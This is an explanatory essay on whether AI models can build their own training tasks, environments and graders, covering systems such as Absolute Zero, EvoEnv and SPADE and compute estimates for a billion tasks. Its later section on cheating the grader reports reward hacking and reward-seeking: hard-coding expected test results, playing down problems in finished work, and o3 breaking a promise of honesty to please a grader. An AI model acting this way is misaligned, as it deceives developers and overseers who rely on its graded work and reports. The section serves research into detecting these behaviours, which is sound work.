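Nesov's claim is about deep skills, and he does not deny that models learn something from their context. One of his readers pointed out that Claude can play a made-up board game tolerably well after reading the rules and some sample games. The reader suggested that if Claude wrote down its mistakes, a fresh copy that read the notes would play better, and the process could continue. Nesov answered that learning the rules is different from playing as well as the best people. Some of what an expert knows can't usefully be written down, because anyone reading it would have to practice before they could apply it.

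A second experiment by Tang gives this distinction some support. Tang gave an older 3-billion-weight model with no special chess training up to ten tries at each move. When each rejected move was followed by an explanation of what was wrong, the model found a legal move in 95 per cent of positions, compared with 51 per cent without explanations. It found a correct move in 21 per cent, up from 2 per cent. Feedback in the context therefore taught the model to follow the rules much better than it taught it to play well. Even the 21 per cent overstates the model's ability, because a chess engine decided which moves to reject.

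The harder objection is that training might be able to teach models how to pick up new tasks. Some participants in these discussions think models struggle with long, unfamiliar projects simply because they have never practiced learning over several days, much as students who have written only short essays struggle with their first long one. Others reply that people who had done nothing longer than an eight-hour school project would probably still manage a year-long one after a bad start. If the first group is right, developers could train models on long projects that require learning along the way, and one generation might then pick up many skills without waiting for the next. Nesov accepts that in-context learning could be strong enough in principle. He doubted that it was on track to get there because the larger models of 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, still could not learn difficult skills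 that way. Several generations of models have followed, so this observation is out of date.

In the LessWrong discussion *beliefs and position mid 2026*, one participant doubted that language models could ever create a new branch of mathematics, arguing that the necessary training data could not exist even in principle. That claim now looks too strong, given the open problems that models solved in 2026, although proving an old conjecture is different from founding a field. Nesov, who sees a different obstacle, thinks RLVR can already produce world-class skill from a reasonable amount of data, but that deep skills will arrive "at the speed of model releases", which he puts at weeks to months.

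### Learning after release

Continual learning would remove that wait if it worked fully. People want it for ordinary jobs as much as for research. For example, a biologist may need to distinguish two kinds of cell that look almost the same on her laboratory's slides. Developers could easily train a model to do this, but they would have to repeat the process for countless small skills in every workplace. Four methods might let a model learn such skills on the job, and they differ in how much they can store and in what produces the learning.

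The simplest is a longer context, which can hold documents, corrections and worked examples from months of use. Nesov suspects that much of what companies call continual learning will be a context without a fixed limit. This would preserve far more of what a model has been told, but it would not make the model better at turning what it reads into skill. The biologist's model could keep every corrected slide and still misjudge the next one.

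A second method changes a small set of weights for each user. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's large tables of weights alone and adds a correction to each, formed by multiplying two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the correction needs only about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent of that number. A company can therefore keep a separate correction for every customer while all of them share the main model. Nesov considers LoRA almost as good as changing all the weights when training is short, but expects problems with the long training that a deep skill requires. LoRA stores what training teaches, but somebody still has to supply the tasks and the grader.

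A third possibility is a large recurrent state, a block of numbers that the model updates as it reads and carries from one stretch of text to the next. Nesov estimates that 2026 hardware could support an 85-gigabyte state for each user for an extra $10 per million tokens. He bases this on how fast chips read memory. At about $3.40 an hour, $10 rents one chip for 10,600 seconds, which is long enough for a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second to read 85 gigabytes a million times, once for every token. A state of that size is as large as some complete language models, so it could hold almost any skill. But nobody knows how to train a model to update its state so that it acquires skills as strong as those from RLVR.

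Finally, a company can train on records of its models' work. One LessWrong participant imagined a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience, which the company would use to pretrain the successor a month later. The successor could learn anything that models can learn in training, but this is the slow process that Nesov describes, with a shorter interval.

Training on real work also provides little feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, considers tasks where a single attempt takes more than a million tokens. If the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, the model gets at most one bit of information from it, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Oxford AIGI estimates that reinforcement learning now yields about a millionth as much information as pretraining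 for the same amount of computation.

One bit can still help a model a lot, since ten are enough to pick out one of 1,024 strategies it already has. Building a new skill should take far more bits, as the 350,000 attempts at Manufactoria suggest. Learning on the job would then take the least data where the model already has most of what it needs, and the most for the deep skills in Nesov's argument. Nesov is less worried about the amount of data than about whether models can turn a job into suitable practice tasks.

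Some companies are betting that learning after release can do more than this. In his newsletter, Clark describes Noeri, a startup that has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning. It uses test-time training, which changes a model's weights while it works on a problem, and self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher and learns from its mistakes. Noeri claims that its work on test-time training has produced new capabilities and led to new discoveries, but Clark notes that the company has given few technical details. If models can learn deep skills this way, developers will not have to train a successor to add them.

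Sun and colleagues have already shown that a model can gain a strong but narrow new skill after release. Qwen3-4B was a finished public model when they taught it Manufactoria, and publication had not made its weights any harder to change. People arranged all of its practice. They invented the language, wrote the puzzle generators, noticed that ordinary scoring was not producing progress, and introduced partial credit. A model that could do those things itself would not need to wait for its developer's next release, though it would still need the 350,000 attempts.

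## How a model can make its own tasks, environments and graders

To arrange its own practice, a model needs problems that it sometimes fails and a reliable way to tell when it has succeeded. Researchers have built many systems that produce both, and most of them run some version of this loop:

1. Find a weakness by looking at where the current model's attempts fail.
2. Have a model write a new environment that exercises the weak skill.
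3. Run checks on the environment and discard it if it is broken.
4. Draw tasks from the environment.
5. Have the model attempt each task several times.
6. Run the grader on every attempt.
7. Change the weights so that successful attempts become more likely.
8. Retire whatever has become too easy, and start again.

Drawing tasks, attempting them, grading the attempts and updating the weights is ordinary RLVR. Here, a model also does the work that people did for Manufactoria. Often the same model writes the environments and solves them, using a different prompt for each role. Researchers call these roles the proposer and the solver. Some systems divide the work further. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that turns software projects into training material with three agents, which build the environment, write the tests and write the problem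 statement.

### An environment as a short program

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write small programs that can each produce any number of problems, so that the model doesn't have to answer every problem itself and risk being trained on wrong answers. Each program has four routines: a sampler picks the details of a new problem at random, an oracle computes a reference answer, a renderer turns the details into a prompt in ordinary language, and a scorer grades the reply.

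One of their examples is a puzzle in which the solver must choose numbers from a list that add up to a target. Suppose the sampler picks 8 and 13 as a hidden solution, adds 3, 4 and 10 as distractors, and shuffles all five numbers. The oracle adds up the hidden numbers to get the target, 21, and stores 8 and 13 as the reference answer. The renderer writes a prompt asking for numbers from the list that sum to 21. If the model replies with 8 and 13, the scorer confirms that they add up to 21 and are both in the list, and returns 1. It also returns 1 for 3, 8 and 10, another valid solution. A reply of 10 and 11 gets 0, because 11 is not in the list. A scorer that only compared replies with the reference answer would mark 3, 8 and 10 wrong.

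The program is about 30 lines long and can produce a practically unlimited number of these puzzles. Each difficulty level adds four numbers to the list, but a longer list is not necessarily harder, since it usually contains more correct answers too. The only dependable way to learn how hard a puzzle is for a particular model is to have the model try it.

### Problems that the proposer cannot solve

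Shi and colleagues argue that a model can set itself problems whose answers it cannot reliably work out itself, because writing or checking a procedure is often easier than carrying it out. In the number puzzle, checking a solution takes only addition, although finding one takes a search. For sorting, the model knows a complete method and can write one line of code that sorts any list, but it makes mistakes when it sorts a long list in words. In both cases, the computer does the part that the model cannot do reliably.

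This supports Nesov's claim that posing a good puzzle takes less expertise than solving it, at least for puzzles that fit in a short program. But a model that can write a sorting program has little need to sort by hand, so practising on such puzzles is worthwhile only if it improves the model's reasoning in general. Scores on unrelated tests are therefore more informative than scores on the puzzles. Shi and colleagues do not claim that their method would work for open-ended judgement, human preferences or long physical simulations, where nobody can write a compact scorer.

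### Checking an environment before using it

Models often write faulty environments, so Shi and colleagues' system, EvoEnv, runs five mechanical checks. The code must contain the required routines and run on several random seeds. The same seed must always give the same problem, and different seeds must give different problems. The scorer must accept the reference answer and reject altered or malformed versions of it.

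A program can pass all of these checks and still compute something other than what its prompt asks for. The same model therefore reviews the code three times, alongside some sample problems, and the system rejects the environment if any review finds a likely bug. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, judged 35 of 79 environments that had passed every mechanical check to be buggy. One review by the smaller model caught 12 of these 35, and three reviews together caught 30. The reviews do not affect the proposer's reward, so training does not directly teach the proposer to write code that merely looks right to the reviewer. Some faulty graders still get through, and they are one of the main limits on training on self-made tasks.

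Larger environments need other checks. For command-line tasks, *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has a model rewrite the instructions, files, tests and a reference solution together, and keeps the result only if the reference solution gets full marks. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also checks that an empty solution fails. Together, the two checks show that a task is possible and that its tests are not trivially easy to pass, but they do not show that the instructions tell the solver everything the tests require.

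### Why difficulty matters

In its usual form, GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it counts as +3.87 and each failure as −0.26, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. With 0 or 16 successes, the model still learns nothing.

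The total amount of pushing also depends on how many attempts succeed. If a fraction p of n attempts succeed, the absolute values of A add up to

2n√(p(1 − p))

For 16 attempts, this gives 16 when half succeed, 13.9 when a quarter succeed and 7.7 when only one succeeds. Tasks of medium difficulty therefore change the weights most, although a larger change is not necessarily more useful.

Very hard tasks also waste computing power. A model that solves a task 5 per cent of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 44 per cent of the time. If it solves the task 1 per cent of the time, it will fail all 16 about 85 per cent of the time. A generator that keeps making tasks that are too easy or too hard can therefore teach the model very little, even if it makes many tasks.

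Asking a model for a difficult task may not produce one. According to *AutoGym* (2026), when a model writes a task in a single pass, other models of similar ability can often solve it, because only the wording is complicated. Many systems therefore also train the model that writes the tasks, rewarding it for tasks of the right difficulty.

### The learnability reward and Absolute Zero

The best-known early system of this kind comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. It estimates a task's success rate s from several attempts by the solver and rewards the proposer as follows:

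- if s = 0 or s = 1, the reward is 0
- otherwise, the reward is 1 − s

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right in seven of eight. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves.

Other researchers target a lower success rate. Shi and colleagues give the highest reward at 0.3, with the reward falling on both sides in a bell curve. They chose a figure below one half because a task that the solver gets right half the time soon becomes too easy as the solver improves. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which is designed for longer tasks, the proposer and solver take turns training. While the proposer trains, the solver's weights stay fixed and it makes eight attempts at each task, used only to estimate difficulty. The solver then trains on the tasks with fresh attempts.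 The difficulty estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a task with a true success rate of 30 per cent.

A moderate success rate also doesn't prove that a task is worth learning, since a badly worded riddle or a guessing game may have one. *CompassPlay* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the proposer for where a task moves the solver, not for difficulty alone.

The tasks in Absolute Zero consist of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might reverse a list, so that the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 3, 2, 1. The system hides one of the three parts, and the solver must predict the output, find an input that would give the output, or write the program from examples of what it does. The system runs the program in Python to get the correct output, so the model never has to supply it. To pass the checks, a program must run without an error,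 avoid a list of risky software packages, and give the same output when run twice. Training began from one example, a program that returned its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had specialised for code. Its average score in programming and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had chosen. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code.

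Much of the rise in mathematics may come from ability that almost any good post-training would have brought out, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 37.0 after ordinary post-training. The benefit also depended on the starting model. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, which suggests that the method works better with larger models. But Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that uses human-made mathematics problems.

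### From single tasks to whole environments

An Absolute Zero task is a single problem, but EvoEnv's environments are more useful because the system can check an environment once and then draw many fresh problems from it. Shi and colleagues started with ten environments that people had written or adapted, and trained three models for 100 steps each. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, none of which supplied training problems.

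| Model | Before | After EvoEnv | After practice on hand-made environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 53.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

EvoEnv's gains over the untrained models are small but consistent. Its advantage over hand-made environments is harder to interpret. Training on the hand-made environments made two of the models worse, and training on a public set of 17,000 mathematics problems made all three worse, lowering the already strong Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 7.6 points. Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to fixed problems that no longer match the model's level. The training settings may also have been wrong for these finished models, in which case EvoEnv's lead is partly due to weak baselines.

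But the course of the training fits their explanation. In the Qwen3-4B-Instruct run, the solver's average score on its own practice problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the proposer kept making them harder. Meanwhile, the solver's accuracy on 50 hand-made environments it had never practiced on rose from 72.4 to 80.4 per cent. With a fixed set of training environments, it stayed near 72 per cent. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, removing the reward for working code and suitable difficulty reduced the average gain from 2.4 points to 0.5, and removing the reward for novelty reduced it to 0.6.

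By the end of the run, the system had added 840 environments to its original ten. An automatic count based on topic found at least 45 distinct types, but 68 per cent of the environments involved number theory. The share of the proposer's candidates that passed the main validation stages rose from 42 per cent in the first ten steps to 63 per cent in the last ten. This improvement matters for Nesov's argument, which requires models to become good at making training material, not only at using it.

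### Redesigning practice around failures

EvoEnv measures how often a model fails but does not ask it to work out why. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can work this out. In the puzzle it used, several pieces must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. People wrote the puzzle generator, and the model could only change the generator's settings. For each of eight grid sizes, the model chose what share of the practice puzzles would be that size, how dense the holes would be, and what share of the puzzles would require a piece to wait. Before each redesign, the model received a count of its failures by type and grid size.

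Qwen3-4B was trained on puzzles with two pieces and tested on puzzles with three, four and five. It solved 14.8 per cent of the three-piece puzzles before training, 40.4 per cent after training with random settings, and 51.7 per cent when it redesigned its own training between rounds. For five-piece puzzles, the corresponding figures were 1.4, 15.1 and 18.7 per cent.

These results overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. Random settings are a weak baseline, and a competent person might have chosen better ones. Chen and colleagues also tried six versions of the information given to the model and kept the one that did best on the test puzzles. When they added full details of the training algorithm, the score with three pieces fell to 38.8 per cent, slightly below the result for random settings. They claim that their model designs environments better than much larger models, including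 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their comparison with those models measures how well each one solves the puzzles.

In the successful redesigns, the model gave the largest grids only 5 per cent of the practice, and then 3 per cent, because they were still too hard for it to learn much from. It concentrated on the sizes just below them. Versions that received less useful information tended to assume that larger grids should always have more holes. When the model saw its own explanation from the previous round, it followed that explanation even where the new failure counts supported a different choice.

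Training on the puzzles also made the model a better designer. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the untrained Qwen3-4B choosing the settings, the solver reached 45.2 per cent with three pieces, compared with 51.7 per cent when the trained model chose them. In its first redesign, the untrained model assigned all the practice to the four smallest grids. The result is a small example of the feedback that recursive self-improvement requires, in which a better solver also makes better training material. The experiment covered 24 settings of a generator that people built, so it cannot show how far such feedback would go.

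### Games, tools and command lines

Real work usually takes many steps, and what happens at each step depends on the ones before. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had models write environments of this kind, either games or sets of simulated software tools with a database behind them. For each environment e, the proposer also writes a hint. Part of its reward is the difference that the hint makes to the solver's average score R:

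R(e with hint) − R(e)

A hint makes no difference if the solver already succeeds without it, or if the environment is impossible or broken, so such environments get none of this part of the reward. The difference is largest when the solver lacks one idea and can use it once the hint supplies it. In one environment, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65. The instructions forbid hints that contain the exact answer, since those would get a high reward without teaching anything. Another 60 per cent of the reward depends on the success rate, which should lie between 40 and 60 per cent.

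A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights raised its average over eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3 by practicing on the games, and to 53.0 when it practiced on hand-made environments instead. With the games, its score rose by 18 points on generated mathematics puzzles and 5 on graduate-level science questions, but by only about 1 on two mathematics competitions. In the experiment with software tools, the gain ranged from 3.6 points on one benchmark to 13.9 on the one most like the practice environments. Models improved most where they had practiced something similar, which matches what Nesov says about jaggedness.

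Even this system often missed the right difficulty. Late in the run, the solver's success rate was between 20 and 80 per cent in only about a third of the new environments. The proposer also needed outside documents to write about, because without them its environments became nearly identical.

Fan and colleagues, who work on Tencent's Hunyuan models, had Claude Opus 5 make existing command-line environments harder in small steps. At each step, it added stages to the job, changed the situation, or replaced a required skill with a less common one. An environment could go through 15 revisions, and each revised version needed a working reference solution. At the stronger settings, three leading models, including Claude Opus 5 itself, eventually fell to zero successes in eight attempts.

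That is good evidence that a model can build tasks it cannot solve, even when the tasks are much larger than number puzzles. The builder has an advantage because it makes one change at a time and knows where the difficulties are, while the solver starts from nothing. Some of the final tasks may have been hard for bad reasons, such as unclear instructions, although automatic reviewers looked for such faults. People helped develop those reviewers by examining accepted environments and turning every problem they found into a new rule.

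Two smaller Qwen models trained on the harder environments for 200 steps. Their best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs, were 71.5 and 64.9 per cent, gains of 14.4 and 18.0 points. When Claude instead studied each student's failures and wrote new environments around them, the best scores were 62.9 and 55.1 per cent. This suggests that finding a model's weaknesses may be less important than the loop at the start of this section implies. Fan and colleagues argue that a model's failures reveal only weaknesses that the existing environments happen to test, and that failures become scarce as the model improves. Their method still used the student's results, since it moved to a harder environment only after more than six of eight attempts had succeeded.

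In this experiment, a strong model taught weaker ones, which is not self-improvement. Fan and colleagues plan to report results in which one model both builds the environments and learns from them.

### What AI companies have disclosed

AI companies have strong reasons to automate this work. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading laboratories are concentrating on more computing power for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues cite press reports that some laboratories have considered spending over $1 billion a year on environments, and that startups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to supply them. This spending is at least as consistent with hiring many people to build environments as with automating the work.

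Fan and colleagues at Tencent report that revised environments remained challenging for a model they were developing, even when it had already trained on the originals. They also collected 47,678 command-line environments from public sources and kept 127, about one in 375. Many of the others were faulty, but the filter also removed environments that Claude Opus 5 solved too often or too quickly. A large public collection may therefore contain little that a strong model can learn from.

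### Could a model use a billion tasks?

Nesov's estimate of a billion tasks starts from a data centre that draws one gigawatt and costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. If a large model's output costs $10 per million tokens, $3 billion pays for 300 trillion tokens. He assumes the model attempts each task 16 times and uses 20,000 tokens per attempt, or 320,000 tokens per task. At that rate, 300 trillion tokens are enough for about 940 million tasks, which he rounds to a billion.

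None of these inputs is certain, and the answer changes a great deal with some of them:

| Change to the estimate | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 940 million |
| Five gigawatts instead of one | 4.7 billion |
| $2 per million tokens | 4.7 billion |
| $30 per million tokens | 310 million |
| 8 attempts per task | 1.9 billion |
| 80 attempts per task | 190 million |
| Half the money goes to other work | 470 million |
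| 1 million tokens per attempt | 19 million |
| $30 per million tokens, 80 attempts of 1 million tokens, half the money for other work | 600,000 |

Liu and colleagues had their solver play each game 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it, so eighty attempts is not an extreme figure. The other work includes updating the weights and trying out environments that turn out to be useless, and Nesov counts neither of these separately.

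The length of an attempt matters most. His 20,000 tokens seem reasonable for a modest job. By the end of training, Fan and colleagues' models produced about 1,100 to 1,200 tokens per turn, so a 30-turn job would take around 35,000. But the long tasks that Oxford AIGI considers take over a million tokens per attempt, and learning to build a new model probably requires practice on long jobs. A realistic mixture might contain hundreds of millions of short tasks and a few million long ones.

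Writing the environments need not take much compute. EvoEnv allows about 8,000 tokens for each candidate, and its settings imply that it generated about 12,800 candidates to get its 840 environments, or about 15 for each one it kept. That is about 120,000 tokens per environment, more than a third of what Nesov allows for all the attempts at a task. This would add substantially to the compute for each task if every environment produced only one, but if each produced 1,000, it would add only 120 tokens per task.

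Nesov's main conclusion, that people could not write the tasks by hand, holds for most of this range. If an expert needs two hours per task, a billion tasks would take a million people a year, and 19 million tasks would take 19,000 people a year. At that rate, a few hundred people could write the 600,000 very long tasks at the bottom of the range in a year, but each of those tasks would probably take much more than two hours.

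Existing systems are far from a billion environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, lists one system that generated over 1,000 and another that generated over 45,000 from about 10,000 software projects. The second system's results on SWE-bench Verified improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of environments, so each tenfold increase added a similar gain. Going from 45,000 to a billion would take a little more than four tenfold increases. If the pattern continued, a model would gain about as much from going from 100 million environments to a billion as it had from going from 100 to 1,000.

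That pattern concerns one benchmark, where many environments train the same skill. Nesov, however, wants a billion tasks to cover the many narrow skills that models now lack. For that purpose, the number of distinct skills matters more than the number of tasks. EvoEnv's 840 environments covered about 45 types of puzzle.

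## What limits training on self-made tasks

A model learns little from tasks whose graders reward wrong answers, however many and varied the tasks are. People also write faulty graders, but they rarely make exactly the same mistakes as the model they are training. A model that writes both the tests and the attempts often makes the same mistake in both, and then nothing inside the training loop reveals the error.

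### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Suppose a model is repairing a function that counts the days between two dates, and it has learned the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, which is false for 1900. If it also writes the tests, their expected answers contain the same error. Of eight attempts, six treat 1900 as a leap year and pass, while two handle it correctly and fail. The average grade is 0.75, and training scores each attempt relative to that average, so each wrong repair gets +0.25 and each correct one gets −0.75. Correct repairs become rarer until every attempt passes the tests with a function that still miscounts the days.

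Random grading mistakes do much less damage. If a grader accepts a fraction t of correct attempts and a fraction f of wrong ones, a correct attempt scores on average t − f more than a wrong one. A grader that accepts 90 per cent of correct attempts and 20 per cent of wrong ones keeps 70 per cent of the score gap that a perfect grader would give, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. In the leap-year example, t is 0 and f is 1, so the model learns in the wrong direction.

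*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) compared learning with and without an outside check. The experiment used 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of zeros and ones. A learner saw the first eight digits and looked for the rule among 11,250 candidates. It then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds, from one of three sources.

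| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 later digits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true rule, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true rule, at the position the learner was least sure of | 100% | 100% |

The learner that trained on its own predictions did barely better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. In all three versions, the learner's rule agreed perfectly with the digits it had accepted, so a consistency check would not have revealed the first learner's errors.

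The design nearly guarantees the gap of about 45 points, because the first learner had eight true digits and no way to get more. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits of information. If each true digit rules out half of the remaining rules, eight digits leave about 44 rules, and five or six more digits identify the right one. The learner that chose its own questions needed 5.0 rounds on average. The experiment also trained no language model on tasks, and its "verifier" supplied correct answers, whereas an RLVR grader shows only whether an attempt passed, so it would be wrong to expect gains of 45 points from adding a verifier to a real training run.

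Zenil and colleagues think some systems that make their own training data avoid this limit. A chess program that plays against itself generates all its own games, but the rules of chess determine who won. Similarly, a proof checker can reject a model's proof regardless of the model's confidence in it. By this standard, Absolute Zero and most of EvoEnv have an outside check, since Python computes the answers. However, EvoEnv relies on the same model to judge whether an environment's code does what its prompt describes.

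A loop with no new evidence can also make better use of the evidence it has. In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues fixed the evidence at 16 digits and had a program search through longer and longer candidate rules. The program averaged the predictions of all the rules that fit and predicted later digits with 74.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.4 per cent for a small neural network trained on the same 16 digits. The right rule was always among those the program could search, an advantage researchers cannot count on.

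Outside checks may not have to keep pace with the amount of self-made training. In a simple model from the same paper, each generation learns a share α of its behaviour from a correct outside source and copies the rest from its predecessor. After t generations, the part of the original error that remains is

β_t = (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) … (1 − α_{t−1})

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining error is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero even though the outside share does too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. People could therefore check a smaller and smaller part of an automated process, as long as their part did not shrink too quickly. The model assumes that the outside source is right and that the successor learns from it perfectly.

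Good graders are hardest to get in new fields. A fixed rule such as checkmate defines one bounded task, but Nesov's process is supposed to teach itself subjects that its developers never covered, so it would have to improve its graders along with its models. Nesov answers that recognising a correct solution takes less skill than finding one. This helps most where a computer or an experiment can check the solution.

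### Cheating the grader

A correct grader can still be easy to fool. Reward hacking means getting a high grade without doing the job the grade was meant to measure. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists common examples in current models, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, training on the test set, and playing down problems in finished work. A model repairing the date function might open the test file, find that it checks only three pairs of dates, and hard-code the right number for each.

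RLVR reinforces such a cheat as strongly as a real solution, because both get the same grade. The usual defence is to keep some tests out of the model's reach. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance, keeps its hidden tests and grading criteria in a separate container. The model can submit work to this container but cannot look inside it. People can carefully design one such barrier and reuse it for many tasks, but a model that writes millions of graders will sometimes leave a gap that no person notices.

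A model may also go beyond individual tricks and learn to work out what any grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what models believe about their graders.

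The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Any difference in the copies' behaviour showed how much the grader's preferences in particular influenced the model. The researchers did not put the claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In tests that did use the prompt, some models chose the user's preference because they expected the real grader to reward it.

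Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it in 40 per cent of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Across 14 programming tests on harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, o3 also followed the grader's preference more often later in training. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

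Learning to cheat seems to make a model respond more to its grader's supposed wishes. These wishes shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack.

The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released product receives. Both sets of invented documents also had a side effect: they made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because they talked so much about honesty. These problems do not easily explain the large change between the early and late versions. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect, which shows that RLVR does not always produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement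 learning to develop it, or may not have been capable enough.

### Why variety may encourage reward-seeking

When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually train it on more varied tasks, because a trick that works in one environment fails in the next. But working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly every environment. Suppose a company runs 100,000 practice attempts, spread evenly across different kinds of environment. A skill that is useful in only one kind gets 10,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but only 100 if there are 1,000. In both cases, all 100,000 attempts can reinforce a habit that helps everywhere.

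*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a much simpler mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough.

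A trait can spread even if no grader ever looks at it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in the share T of attempts that have a trait is

ΔT = Cov(w, s)

Here s is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 per cent of attempts. Of those attempts, 80 per cent pass, compared with 50 per cent of the others. If an update makes every passing attempt 1.2 times as likely, the share that reason about the grader rises to about 10.5 per cent. That is a small change, but a training run has hundreds or thousands of updates. In a small test with GRPO, traits that tended to accompany good actions spread as the equation predicts, even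 though the reward never depended on them.

The argument from variety applies equally to arithmetic, checking one's work and other general habits that developers want, so it does not show that reward-seeking will prevail. That depends on how often the model already reasons about graders, how much this reasoning improves its grades, and how quickly it can learn to do the tasks honestly instead. Reward-seeking has less of an advantage when a grader is hard to predict or when predicting it would do little to improve the model's grades.

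Reward-seeking need not slow the learning of skills, because a reward-seeking model still has to do the work when a task has an accurate grader. It causes more trouble in the other half of Nesov's loop, where the model makes training material for its successor. A proposer that has learned to aim at its automatic checks may produce environments that look ideal but teach nothing useful, and people could read only a tiny sample of them. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against such behaviour may just teach the model more about what its graders reward. They describe another remedy, inoculation prompting, as a partial solution. It involves telling the model during training that a particular cheat is allowed, so that the model does not learn to cheat against instructions.

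### Narrow practice

Self-made tasks also tend to cluster in a few subjects. Number theory, for example, makes up a large share of EvoEnv's environments. Copying from one generation to the next should cause little of this by itself. In Zenil and colleagues' simplest case, each generation is trained only on N random samples from the last one, and on average 1/N of the remaining diversity is lost each time. With a million samples, ten generations would lose about 0.001%. The clustering in EvoEnv must therefore have another cause. The model probably found number theory puzzles easy to write and check, and training rewarded it for the ones that passed.

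Training on a narrow set of tasks can make a model worse at others. *EliteReplay* (2026) reports that several training methods raised a model's success on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, from 25.3 per cent to between 52 and 56 per cent. Three of them also lowered its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 28.3 per cent to between 25 and 27 per cent. The EliteReplay method, which is designed to preserve varied solutions, avoided most of this loss. In 128 attempts at a BIRD question, it found an average of 9.1 different correct strategies, compared with 6.2 for another method that solved almost the same share of the questions. Better training methods can therefore preserve some of the variety a model already has, but they cannot supply practice in subjects the tasks leave out.

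### Reed's case that a data centre lacks the right problems

Some skills may be impossible to practice inside a data centre. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated group of AI researchers to raise its models' scores on its own tests while the models hardly improve at tasks in the outside world.

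Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practice, citing their uneven abilities and the company Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix a single observed failure. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies would have shown this by now and would not need to fix failures one at a time.

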